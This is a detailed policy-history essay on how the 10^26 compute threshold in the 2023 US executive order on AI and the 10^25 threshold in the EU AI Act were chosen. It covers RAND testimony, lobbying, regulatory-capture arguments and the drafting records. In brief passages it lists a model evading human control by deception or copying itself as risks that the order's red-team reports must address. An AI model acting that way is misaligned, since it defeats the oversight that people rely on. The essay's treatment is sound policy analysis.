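Hadfield was also at the University of Toronto. A ninth author, Yonadav Shavit, listed Harvard as his affiliation but did the work as a contractor for OpenAI. Leung, O'Keefe and Barnhart were among the six lead authors. No author listed Anthropic, though its co-founder Jack Clark appears in the acknowledgements.

According to the paper's disclaimer, authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim, or any endorsement "on the part of any individual's organization". Some listed authors had only commented on a draft or attended a workshop. The author list is good evidence that people inside three leading developers had seen the number by July, but not that OpenAI, Google or Microsoft asked the government to adopt it.

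Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, had already suggested 10^26 to Congress two weeks earlier. He testified to a House committee on 22 June, the day Altman sent the Senate his written answers, and recommended making companies report very large computing clusters, training runs and models, "such as those involving over 10 to the 26 operations" (Hendrix, 2023, in *Transcript*). RAND does not sell AI models, though Matheny was also one of the first trustees of a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

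Microsoft and OpenAI employees also contributed less publicly, by giving technical input to workshops that summer on how to define frontier AI. Helen Toner of Georgetown University and Timothy Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, ran the workshops. Toner sat on the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, and Fist had co-written the July paper. They concluded that a compute threshold would be useful but would not be enough on its own for long.

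Toner and Fist worried mainly about evasion. They expected developers to find creative ways of counting compute if crossing a threshold brought strict duties, just as some American bank customers split large sums to avoid the reports that banks must file on transactions above $10,000. They considered licensing premature and recommended starting with a register of frontier models.

### What the dissenters wanted

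Other companies objected to regulating models by their general power, whether measured in operations or abilities. At the hearing on 16 May, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked Congress to regulate AI at the point "where it's touching people and society", with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. She also wanted companies held responsible for harm they were already causing, such as spreading false information about elections.

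Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that IBM's approach of regulating uses would be enough, because the same tool could write a joke or help commit election fraud. Lawmakers would have to anticipate each dangerous use, while a law based on models could require developers to look for dangers before anyone used the model. But IBM's approach would cover a small model that a bank uses to reject loan applicants unfairly, which a threshold of 10^26 operations would exclude.

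Meta signed the White House commitments, but it had more to lose than its rivals from rules on releasing models. On 18 July it published Llama 2 for anyone to download. The largest version had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so training took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the later American threshold. In October, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that regulating AI research and development was counterproductive, and argued for regulating products instead. He accused the large companies calling for regulation of research and development of seeking regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes the rules for its own benefit.

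Clement Delangue defended open-source development at the House hearing in June. He headed Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and said users had shared more than 200,000 there, 5,000 of them in the previous week. Many were small, specialised systems for fields such as finance, biology and chemistry. He considered open science and open source critical to spreading the benefits of AI and keeping the United States in the lead.

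At the same hearing, Shahin Farshchi of the venture capital firm Lux Capital was more concerned about access to computing than about regulation. The most advanced generative models cost over $100 million to train, and Google and Microsoft were investing in start-ups on condition that they spent the money on the investor's cloud services. Farshchi asked Congress to fund a public computing resource for researchers and to help competing suppliers provide chips to start-ups. Lux had led Hugging Face's latest funding round, so the two witnesses shared a financial interest.

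The best-known European opponents, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, argued that the AI Act should regulate applications and leave the underlying models largely alone. In November 2023, the French, German and Italian governments took a similar position and proposed codes of conduct for the models instead of detailed legal duties.

These objections were mostly to licensing and to regulating the technology itself, not to a threshold of 10^26 operations, which none of these companies had been asked to accept. A reporting rule at that level would have affected almost none of the models that Delangue and Farshchi were defending. One of Farshchi's examples, MosaicML's MPT-7B, had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 4 × 10^22 operations. The threshold was about 2,400 times higher.

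### Did the incumbents write a rule to burden their rivals?

The accusation of regulatory capture had already come up at the Senate hearing in May. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, warned that a new agency might "keep out the little players" by imposing costs that only large companies could afford. Altman had just told the senators that regulators should put pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading developers, and leave startups and open-source projects room to work. But he also saw some benefit in having few leading developers, because a government would have fewer companies to watch.

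There are good reasons to suspect self-interest in OpenAI's and Microsoft's requests for licensing, because licences can keep competitors out of a market. Microsoft offered to help define the threshold and proposed licensing data centres, a business in which it was already one of the largest companies. In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported a Senate plan for licensing by an independent body. He praised the plan for building on the White House commitments, which Microsoft had helped to make (Smith 2023).

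The rule that the White House adopted in October 2023 poorly fits the accusation that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic designed it to hold back rivals. A rival would have to spend something like $70 million to $100 million on one training run to reach 10^26 operations, and the reports it then had to send would cost little by comparison. When the rule was adopted, the three accused companies were the likeliest to cross the threshold first. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to cross it came from xAI, which was a newer rival, but its founder was among the richest people in the world. The order also did not include the licences that OpenAI and Microsoft had requested.

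A better argument for regulatory capture is that the incumbents protected their own products. In 2023 the threshold imposed no requirements on them for any known model, while a threshold of 10^25 would probably have covered GPT-4. OpenAI had publicly argued that existing systems did not need licences or audits. If the companies did influence the number, they seem to have spared themselves more than they burdened others. But a government that only wanted notice of unprecedented models would also have left existing ones out.

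Opponents could also reply that the rule might have changed later. Officials could adjust the order's threshold, computation was getting cheaper, and the reporting system might have become a licensing system. On this view, the dissenters' fears would have been reasonable even though the original rule did not affect them. Nobody can test whether this would have happened, because the order was revoked in January 2025.

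The accusation is more plausible for the European threshold. Mistral raised €105 million in its first funding round in June 2023. At 2024 prices, a training run of 10^26 operations would have used up most of that money, while a run of 10^25 would have taken less than a tenth of it. A well-funded start-up could therefore afford to cross the European threshold, and would then have had to evaluate and secure its model. Established companies such as OpenAI would have had the same duties, but with larger legal and safety teams to carry them out.

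Later events don't settle what the companies wanted in 2023. Fortune (2025) contrasted Altman's request for a licensing agency with his appearance before another Senate committee in May 2025, when the main subject was competition with China. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described Altman and Smith as urging a hands-off approach. Peter Wildeford, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, said Altman now thought requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". If OpenAI had wanted licences mainly to hold back competitors, the change is puzzling, since it had more competitors in 2025. But the company may have concluded that licences would slow its own releases, or Altman may have adapted to a new government. Anthropic moved in the other direction and in June 2026 proposed letting the government block dangerous deployments (Tech Newsday,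 *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*, 2026).

Documents from before 30 October 2023 could settle the matter, especially drafts of the order with different thresholds and messages between companies and officials about those drafts. If a company asked officials to raise the threshold above the compute planned for its next model, that would support the charge that companies were protecting themselves. A request to lower it enough to cover a particular competitor would support the charge that incumbents used it against rivals. Both charges would be much weaker if the drafts already contained 10^26 before any company commented.

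## The record of how the US order came to use 10^26

The closest public match to the order's threshold is in Senate testimony from 19 September 2023, six weeks before President Biden signed the order. Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, gave the testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), to a subcommittee on emerging threats. The second of its six recommendations suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations.

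Alstott had worked on technology and national security at the White House, in both the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council. He testified in his own name, and according to a footnote, RAND did not necessarily share his opinions.

The senators were looking for practical measures. In the official record, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advanced Technology* (2023), Senator Mitt Romney listed ideas he had heard, including tracking powerful chips and testing new models before release. He did not know whether controlling chips was realistic. Alstott had specific proposals for both tracking chips and testing models.

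### "Several times larger than any AI system made before"

Alstott wanted oversight of the hardware, training and release stages of development. Because nobody can take back a published model, he thought the government had to be involved before release. He proposed requiring developers of powerful models to protect them from theft during and after training. The requirement could start at 10^26 operations, which he described as "several times larger than any AI system made before".

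The description fits the evidence available at the time, though Alstott cited no source for the comparison. With GPT-4 at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, the threshold was 4.8 times the largest known training run. Based on the leaked hardware details, the ratio could be anywhere from 4.2 to 5.3. Google's Gemini Ultra, which used an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations, would have reduced the ratio to two, but it was announced in December, and outsiders could not have known this in September.

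The phrase is also the only explanation Alstott gave for the number. It compares 10^26 with existing models but doesn't address how dangerous a model of that size would be. In the same testimony, he told the senators that existing models could already help terrorists or other non-state groups cause pandemics through biological attacks. If so, models well below 10^26 were already dangerous, and the threshold exempted every model he was already worried about. He may have thought it impractical to impose new duties on models that companies had already released, but he did not discuss this.

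### What happened to the six recommendations

All but one of Alstott's recommendations have some counterpart in Section 4 of the order, which deals with safety and security. The duties are weaker in almost every case:

| Alstott's recommendation | Nearest provision in the order | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Owners of clusters with over 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and check who is running very large computations | 4.2(a): owners report each cluster's existence, location and computing power. 4.2(c) and (d): Commerce proposes rules on foreign cloud customers | No duty to secure the cluster, and identity checks only for foreign customers |
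| 2. Developers of models above 10^26 operations protect them from theft | 4.2(a): developers report what protection they have | Disclosure instead of a security standard |
| 3. Independent assessors examine those models before, during and after training | 4.2(a): developers report the results of red-team tests | No independent assessor and no power to delay a release |
| 4. Companies and government share safety problems under a safe harbour | None in 4.2 | Absent |
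| 5. Gene-synthesis companies check who their customers are | 4.4(b): officials write a framework to encourage screening of customers and orders | Voluntary, except for suppliers to federally funded life-science research |
| 6. Those companies screen any genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | 4.4(b): the same framework | No minimum length given, and voluntary with the same exception |

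Alstott compared the third recommendation, the most demanding, to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. A developer would assess the risks before training, test the model at regular intervals during training, and pass a rigorous review before release. A model that failed could be held back until its developer fixed the problem.

Under the order, a company whose model exceeded 10^26 operations had to describe its security to the government but did not have to meet a minimum standard. Until the government published guidance on red-team testing, the company also had to report the results of any tests it had chosen to run on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and whether the model could copy itself.

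The White House kept the 10^26 threshold but adopted only a reporting requirement, not the mandatory security that Alstott had proposed. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had proposed reporting in his testimony to a House committee in June, giving 10^26 as an example of the size at which companies should report their models. Alstott wrote that his own testimony built on Matheny's.

### A cluster threshold ten times higher

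Alstott defined a large cluster by its number of chips, and the order defined one by its speed. To compare them, multiply the number of chips by the peak speed of each. For 10,000 H100s, using 16-bit numbers, that is:

10,000 × (9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s) ≈ 9.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s

This is a tenth of the order's threshold of 10^20. The older A100 is slower, so the gap is wider:

| Cluster | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Share of the order's threshold |
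|---|---|---|
| 10,000 A100s | 3.1 × 10^18 | 3% |
| 25,000 A100s, the leaked figure for GPT-4 | 7.8 × 10^18 | 8% |
| 10,000 H100s | 9.9 × 10^18 | 10% |
| 101,000 H100s | 1.0 × 10^20 | 100% |

The White House kept one of RAND's public numbers and replaced the other with a higher threshold. If the leak is right, Alstott's proposal would have required OpenAI's partner Microsoft to report the cluster that trained GPT-4, the best-known cluster at the time, but the order did not.

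Published conversions of the order's threshold into chips differ by a factor of two. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* (2023), an alert to the law firm's clients, equates 10^20 operations per second with about 50,000 H100s. The firm used a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second per chip, which Nvidia advertises for 16-bit calculations that skip many of the zeros. Developers rarely train large models that way, so 100,000 is more realistic. The order referred only to a "theoretical maximum" for training AI, without specifying a number format. Even at 50,000 chips, the threshold was five times Alstott's.

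At realistic utilisation, a cluster just at the order's speed threshold could perform 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for models, in about a month. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need most of a year. The drafters may have set the speed threshold to find machines that could train a reportable model quickly, or they may just have picked two round numbers.

Companies could still exceed one threshold without the other. A developer using 30,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach 10^26 operations in about 98 days, and would have to report the model but not the cluster. This gap mattered more for foreign customers of American cloud companies. The order told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreigners' training runs that might produce a model useful for cyberattacks. Until Commerce set its own criteria, a run counted only if it exceeded 10^26 operations and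 used a cluster above the speed threshold, so a foreign customer could have stayed outside the test by renting fewer chips for longer.

Morrison Foerster expected some companies to build models and clusters just below the thresholds, especially if they did not want to share sensitive information with the government. Nvidia had already designed chips to fall just under the limits in American export controls.

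### Why the order asked for reports

A president cannot impose duties on private companies by executive order unless the Constitution or a statute authorizes it. For the reporting rules, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 after the Korean War began. The Act lets presidents direct parts of the economy for national defence, which it defines broadly to include protecting critical infrastructure and preparing for hazards to civilians. The law firm Morrison Foerster considered it an open question whether the Act covered compulsory disclosures about AI models.

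The Commerce Department treated the rules as a kind of industrial survey. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the regulation proposed by its Bureau of Industry and Security, would have amended the department's existing regulations on "Industrial Base Surveys", according to a bureau summary. A power to survey industry more easily justifies asking companies questions than making them meet security standards or wait for an inspector.

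Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI from June 2023, came close to confirming that the law was an obstacle. In June 2024, he said on a podcast of the Washington AI Network (2024) that people were discussing whether the government needed new powers to require more secure AI systems. "We don't have those authorities right now," he said. He also thought that it was up to Congress to decide what else the government could make companies disclose, and that the administration was fully using its existing powers.

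Legal limits therefore probably helped turn Alstott's security duty into a reporting duty. They may not have been the only reason, because Buchanan also defended the lighter approach on its merits. In the same interview, he said that the government did not want to limit AI's potential unduly. At an event held by the Washington think tank CSIS in December 2024, he described the administration's approach as "a light touch" (transcript, *International AI Policy*).

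The reports seem to have taken companies little work. In a late 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan recalled one chief executive's estimate that complying took about one employee-day a year. He did not name the executive, and he had reason to remember a low estimate because he was defending the policy. But the estimate is plausible, since companies mostly had to pass on information they already had.

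### A written definition and a temporary number

The order described the models it was concerned about in two ways. Under the written definition, a dual-use foundation model:

- is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which the model learns from raw data without human labels
- has at least tens of billions of parameters
- can be used in a wide range of contexts
- performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety

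The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically; and evading human control by deception. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop people from using these abilities. In an annotated copy of the order from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), Paul Scharre called all three risks "somewhat speculative". However, he thought early signs in the best existing models suggested that future systems could have such abilities.

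This definition expresses the purpose of the rule, but developers would have trouble applying it before they had a model to test. For the reporting duties, the order therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to define "technical conditions" after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The 10^26 threshold applied only until the Secretary defined those conditions.

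*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* likens the written definition to one in a statute and calls the number a placeholder. The comparison helps separate two decisions. The White House chose to regulate models according to the dangers they might pose, and then used 10^26 as a temporary way to find them.

The two parts could cover different models. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations might have helped people make weapons, but its developer would not have had to report it under the interim test. The order also did not clearly explain whether the developer of a harmless model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could avoid reporting it. Morrison Foerster thought the most likely reading was that any model above the threshold automatically counted as a dual-use foundation model. The interim test covered a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, but companies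 also had to report planned training, so in practice they had to apply the test to an estimate of the operations they would use.

The order gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports but no deadline for replacing the temporary number. Commerce proposed its regulation in September 2024, more than ten months after the order. Companies would have reported every quarter and answered follow-up questions, as described in Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Commerce expected the regulation to affect only a few "well-resourced technology companies", according to Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, and companies that failed to comply would have risked civil and criminal penalties. President Trump revoked the order four months after the proposal.

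The 10^23 threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences has the weakest support of any number in the order. The order gave no reason for it, and Alstott's testimony contains no such threshold, though much of it concerned biological weapons. The best-known scaling experiments of the time had used text, images and speech, so they could not show what 10^23 operations would achieve with DNA or protein data. At 2024 prices, a run that size cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford, so the threshold did not spare small developers either. It also fit poorly with the order's written definition, which called for broad training data and tens of billions of parameters. A protein model with 5 billion parameters would meet neither requirement but would cross the threshold after about 3.3 trillion tokens. The order also commissioned a National Academies study of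 how AI models trained on biological data might increase biosecurity risks, so the White House set the threshold before it had the results. A lower threshold for these models was a reasonable precaution if a narrow biological model could be dangerous with little compute, but how officials arrived at 10^23 is unknown.

### Did officials mean to exempt existing models?

Two remarks by officials suggest that the threshold was aimed at future models rather than existing ones. Morrison Foerster collected both from news reports within about a week of the order's signing. A White House spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the mandate would be "enforceable and apply to all future commercial AI models in the US". Someone who had attended a White House briefing told TIME that an official there had said the threshold was set so that it would not cover current models but probably would cover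 the next generation of state-of-the-art models.

The spokesperson's remark can't be literally true. A future commercial model trained with 10^24 operations would have been exempt unless its training data was mainly biological, and most commercial models use no more than that. The spokesperson may have meant that the rule would apply to new models, not those already on the market. That would agree with what the official said at the briefing, but the remark is too loosely worded to be strong evidence.

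TIME's report is the best evidence of why officials chose a threshold of this size, because it attributes a reason to someone in the administration. Its account is anonymous and relies on an attendee's recollection, but it is consistent with Alstott's description of 10^26 six weeks earlier and with the available estimates of training compute. The White House therefore probably set the threshold deliberately above the compute used to train existing models.

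The reason given at the briefing fits more than one threshold. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would also have excluded GPT-4, by the usual estimate, but it would have covered Gemini Ultra, which fell below the order's threshold by a factor of two. If "the next generation" meant the next few state-of-the-art models, the official's prediction was wrong, since the first model known to have crossed the order's threshold came out in February 2025. Officials may have expected faster growth, or they may have wanted a margin for error because nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly how much compute had been used to train GPT-4. They may also have preferred a round number.

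### The dispute over RAND's role

In December 2023, six weeks after the signing, Politico reported that RAND had helped to write the order. Senator Ted Cruz summarised the article in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Cruz wrote that Politico had found that a senior information scientist and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on Section 4. The scientist was probably Alstott, who held that job title. Cruz also wrote that, a few days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with the drafting.

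RAND described a smaller contribution. According to Cruz, its spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) also quotes him defending the work as RAND's normal business of sharing research and expertise with policymakers.

These accounts are compatible, because a journalist could reasonably call several pages of wording proposed by an outside expert a substantial draft, while the expert's employer could call them an initial recommendation. Neither account establishes whether the proposed wording contained 10^26 or how much officials changed it, both of which matter to the threshold's history. RAND's advice to the White House on the order is documented, because RAND acknowledged it. RAND staff probably also drafted parts of Section 4, since Politico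 reported it and RAND did not flatly deny it.

Cruz was then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, and the letter was openly partisan. He called the order an opportunity for the Biden administration "to spy on Americans and restrict speech" and referred to "woke AI 'safety' standards". The reporting rules in Section 4.2 covered training plans, security and test results, and did not tell companies what opinions their models could express. But the phrase about influencing "real or virtual events" was vague enough to worry someone who already distrusted the administration.

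Cruz also claimed that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. The order covered the subjects of at least five, but Section 4.2 had no safe harbour for sharing safety problems, and the order left out the independent assessments that Alstott wanted. If RAND did supply the first draft, either the White House removed the strongest measures or the draft never included them. This weakens the suggestion that RAND dictated the policy, but RAND may still have supplied the 10^26 figure.

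The letter's more serious charge was a conflict of interest. RAND had received about $16 million in 2023 from Open Philanthropy for work on emerging technology, and Matheny was a trustee of the body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. But Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic, so there was an indirect financial connection.

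In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* drew on more documents, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They concern Matheny's own time at the White House, from March 2021 to June 2022, when he recruited Buchanan from the Georgetown research centre he had founded. Open Philanthropy had provided almost all of the centre's funding. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

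Personal connections help explain how RAND's ideas could have reached the White House so easily. By 2023 Matheny and Alstott were both former White House officials, and Matheny had hired the man who was now the White House's special adviser on AI. But Matheny hired him before joining RAND, and the newspaper did not report how the threshold was chosen. The connections make RAND's influence more likely but don't show what it was.

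### What Buchanan has said about compute

Buchanan's interviews are the most direct evidence linking the scaling experiments to the people who made the policy. He told ChinaTalk that the strongest technical signal had probably been the 2020 scaling-laws paper by Kaplan and colleagues, co-written by Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic. GPT-3 followed a few months later and gave him more evidence that spending on compute made models more capable. He and others who joined the administration in 2021 were already convinced that computing power was central to AI.

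They acted on this belief before they turned to training runs. In October 2022 the administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China, using technical limits on the chips' performance. Buchanan later thought this was the wrong measure and wished they had started with the one they adopted in 2023, which was based on a chip's performance relative to its area. The White House had therefore recently had to revise a computing threshold, which may be why the order told Commerce to update its conditions regularly, although Buchanan did not make that connection.

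In these interviews, he explains why officials would choose compute as their measure, but not why they chose 10^26. He disclosed that he now advises Anthropic and other AI companies, and he was speaking two years after the order, when the importance of compute had become obvious. But he already held this view in the summer of 2020, when he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should pay more attention to computing power and less to data.

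### Possible sources of the number

The 10^26 threshold most likely entered the order through RAND. Alstott proposed a model threshold, a cluster threshold and gene-synthesis screening together, and all three appear in Section 4, the part of the order that RAND staff reportedly worked on. This overlap is stronger evidence than the number alone, which anyone looking for a power of ten above GPT-4's training compute could have chosen. However, the order's cluster threshold differs from Alstott's, and the order adds a biological threshold. This suggests that somebody else also worked on the numbers, or that RAND's private advice differed from its public testimony.

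The number could also have reached officials in other ways. *White House Moves to Regulate AI*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes six months of consultation with AI researchers and others before the order. During that time, Anderljung and colleagues published their paper with 10^26 as an example, and several of them worked at companies that were negotiating commitments with the White House. Officials could have heard the number from several people who had taken it from one another, and treated the repetition as agreement among experts.

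It is unknown who first proposed 10^26. Matheny's testimony came two weeks before Anderljung and colleagues' paper, but a paper with 24 authors takes months to write. Policy researchers were probably sharing the number in conversations and unpublished drafts before the testimony or the paper became public.

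## The record of how the EU AI Act came to use 10^25

Negotiators started 2023 without any compute threshold in the EU's AI Act. Four weeks after President Biden signed his executive order on AI, a draft of the Act included the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. About a week later the draft had 10^25 instead, and negotiators agreed on that figure within days.

### From rules for every model to a special tier

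The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by its uses. According to Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company that supplied a general model only had to cooperate with whoever built a high-risk product on it. The Council, which represents the member governments, settled its position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Council's rules still applied only to high-risk uses, so a developer could have avoided them by forbidding those uses in its terms of use.

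The European Parliament took longer and had time to react to ChatGPT. Its position of 14 June 2023 placed duties on all foundation models, with no compute threshold. Parliament wanted developers to document the computing power they had used. It also wanted a new AI Office to issue guidelines on when training a foundation model counts as "a large training run", but attached no duties to such runs.

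The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated in closed meetings known as trilogues. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, negotiated for the governments. Euractiv reported that on 17 October Spain circulated a paper with possible compromises for the 24 October meeting. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) summarises the paper's three tiers. All foundation models would have transparency duties, and "very capable" ones, identified by their training compute, would have more. Separate rules would cover general-purpose systems with many users. The summary does not give a number of operations.

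After the October meeting, agreement on a tiered approach seemed close, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The Parliament gave up its plan to treat all foundation models alike, and the stricter duties would have fallen mainly on leading providers, most of them outside Europe.

Google objected to using compute as the measure. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), it accepted that larger models tended to be more capable, but only if the design, training method and data stayed the same. It also pointed out that two models could use equal compute but differ in safety if only one developer had checked its data and tested its model carefully. Google wanted regulators to test what models do, much as they crash-test cars. But it admitted that such tests were not yet established, so legislators had no capability test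 ready to write into the law.

That month, an outside research group, the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, proposed an initial threshold of 10^24 operations in *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023). Epoch AI's director had co-founded the group. Bas cited Epoch's data, in which only seven models exceeded that level, and thought these models might be risky enough to deserve special attention. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce and would add models that mattered less. The proposal shows how the datasets could be used to set a threshold in the EU law, but negotiators chose a different one.

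### The American number in a European draft

In November the talks nearly collapsed. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). They also wanted no sanctions at first. The Parliament's negotiators were willing to accept a code if it came with some basic legal duties, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

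On 19 November the Commission circulated a possible compromise. It kept the tiers, but relied on codes of practice for models with systemic risks. The Spanish presidency then sent a version of the rules to the governments' ambassadors on 28 November, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Under this draft, a model belonged to the systemic-risk class if it had "high-impact capabilities" or a significant impact on the EU's internal market. A number served as a shortcut for each test:

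- A model had high-impact capabilities, by presumption, if its training took more than "10~26" operations, evidently a misprint for 10^26.
- It had a significant market impact, by presumption, if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it.

The threshold very probably came from the American order. The draft defined a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, which is the order's wording. Two drafters might independently pick the same power of ten, but they are unlikely to both include assignments, which are an odd thing to count as operations.

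A compute threshold of 10^26 would have covered no known model, but a model with enough business users could still have been classified as posing systemic risk.

### Eight days later

The ambassadors were due to discuss foundation models on 1 December, and France, Germany and Italy still did not support the presidency's approach, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. By 6 December, the day the final trilogue began, there was a fourth version of the text, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). It differed from the November draft in more than the threshold:

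| Provision | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Compute presumption | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^25 operations, counted cumulatively |
| 10,000 business users | Enough for a presumption of market impact | No longer in the classification article |
| Evaluating the model | Duty for all general-purpose models | Duty only for models with systemic risk |
| Adversarial testing | No duty | Duty for models with systemic risk |
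| Notifying the Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the test | Also within two weeks of learning that the model will meet it |
| Changing the thresholds | By implementing act | By delegated act |

Working quickly, the drafters deleted the market-impact test, which had been point (b) in the list of criteria, and moved the Commission's power to designate models into its place. But that power still covered models equivalent to "points a) and b)", so point (b) now referred to itself. The EU AI Act's *Classification of general purpose AI models* (2024), the version ambassadors endorsed in February, refers only to point (a).

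The December text also suggested a much lower threshold for counting a model as general-purpose. A proposed recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede an EU law's articles, gave a billion parameters as a sign of generality if the developer had trained the model on a large amount of data using self-supervision.

On 7 December, a Euractiv report quoted in Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) described a provisional agreement to put every model above 10^25 operations in the systemic-risk class automatically. Negotiators concluded the whole deal during the night of 8 December. These are the figures from the drafts, proposals and press reports up to that point:

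| Date in 2023 | Source | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June | Parliament's position | None; guidelines on "large" training runs to follow |
| October | Bas | 10^24 |
| October | Spanish presidency's three tiers | Based on compute; no figure in the European AI Forum's summary |
| 28 November | Presidency's note to ambassadors | 10^26 |
| 6 December | Fourth version of the compromise | 10^25 |
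| 7 December | Euractiv, quoted by Open Future | 10^25 |

These texts don't show who lowered the number. The presidency sent out the November draft, but the December version marks its changes against a "Commission compromise proposal v2", so the Commission had written at least one of the versions. Kutterer likewise describes the deal as guided by a non-public Commission text and the presidency's proposals. The change could have come from the Commission or the presidency, or from the Parliament during the talks.

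### The Commission's explanation

TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* reported that the Commission told journalists at a briefing after the deal that it had aimed the threshold at the then-current generation of frontier models. The article also reported that negotiators had not discussed whether GPT-4 or Google's Gemini would be covered. The Commission called 10^25 an initial threshold and expected to combine it with other benchmarks later.

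The threshold was therefore meant to cover existing models. Setting it required an estimate of how much compute those models had used, but not knowledge of how much compute makes a model dangerous. The reported remark that nobody had discussed particular models is harder to believe, since it is hard to aim a threshold at the frontier without some idea of which models are there. Negotiators may have avoided naming companies in the talks, or they may have left the estimates to technical staff.

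In a separate statement on the deal, the European Commission (2023) said that negotiators had "carefully calibrated this approach, in order to avoid excessive burden". The remark refers to the rules for general-purpose models as a whole and doesn't explain the choice of 10^25.

### What the number means in the Act

The Act links compute to risk in two steps. First, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Second, Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and Recital 111 adds that a model with such capabilities should count as presenting systemic risks.

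A model therefore enters the class because it is among the most capable of its time, even if nobody has shown it to be dangerous. The European Commission's published questions and answers similarly describe systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The reasoning is precautionary, since nobody yet knows everything the newest models can do. According to the recital, people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market.

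Read literally, Article 3(64) covers a new model only if it is about as good as the leading one. In December 2023, 10^25 operations was about half of GPT-4's estimated compute and a fifth of Gemini Ultra's, so a model trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations would probably have been somewhat weaker than either. The presumption therefore covered slightly more models than the definition did, and the provider of a weaker model had to argue that its model didn't meet the definition.

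Under Recital 111, thresholds and benchmarks should also be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. The scaling experiments provided almost no evidence linking compute to systemic risk, so in 2023 the threshold did not meet this standard.

The Act exempts providers who publish a model under an open-source licence from some of its duties, but Fortune (2023) reported that this exemption would not apply to models with systemic risk. A company like Meta would therefore lose the exemption, as well as gain new duties, if one of its open-source models crossed 10^25.

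### A model above the line

Suppose a company plans a model with 50 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens. By the formula 6 × P × D, the main run will take 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. But Recital 111 also counts synthetic data and fine-tuning. The company will use another of its models, with 100 billion parameters, to write 4 trillion tokens of training text. Writing text needs only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter for each token:

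2 × (1 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^23

Fine-tuning adds 3 × 10^23. The total is 1.01 × 10^25, and the model is over the line.

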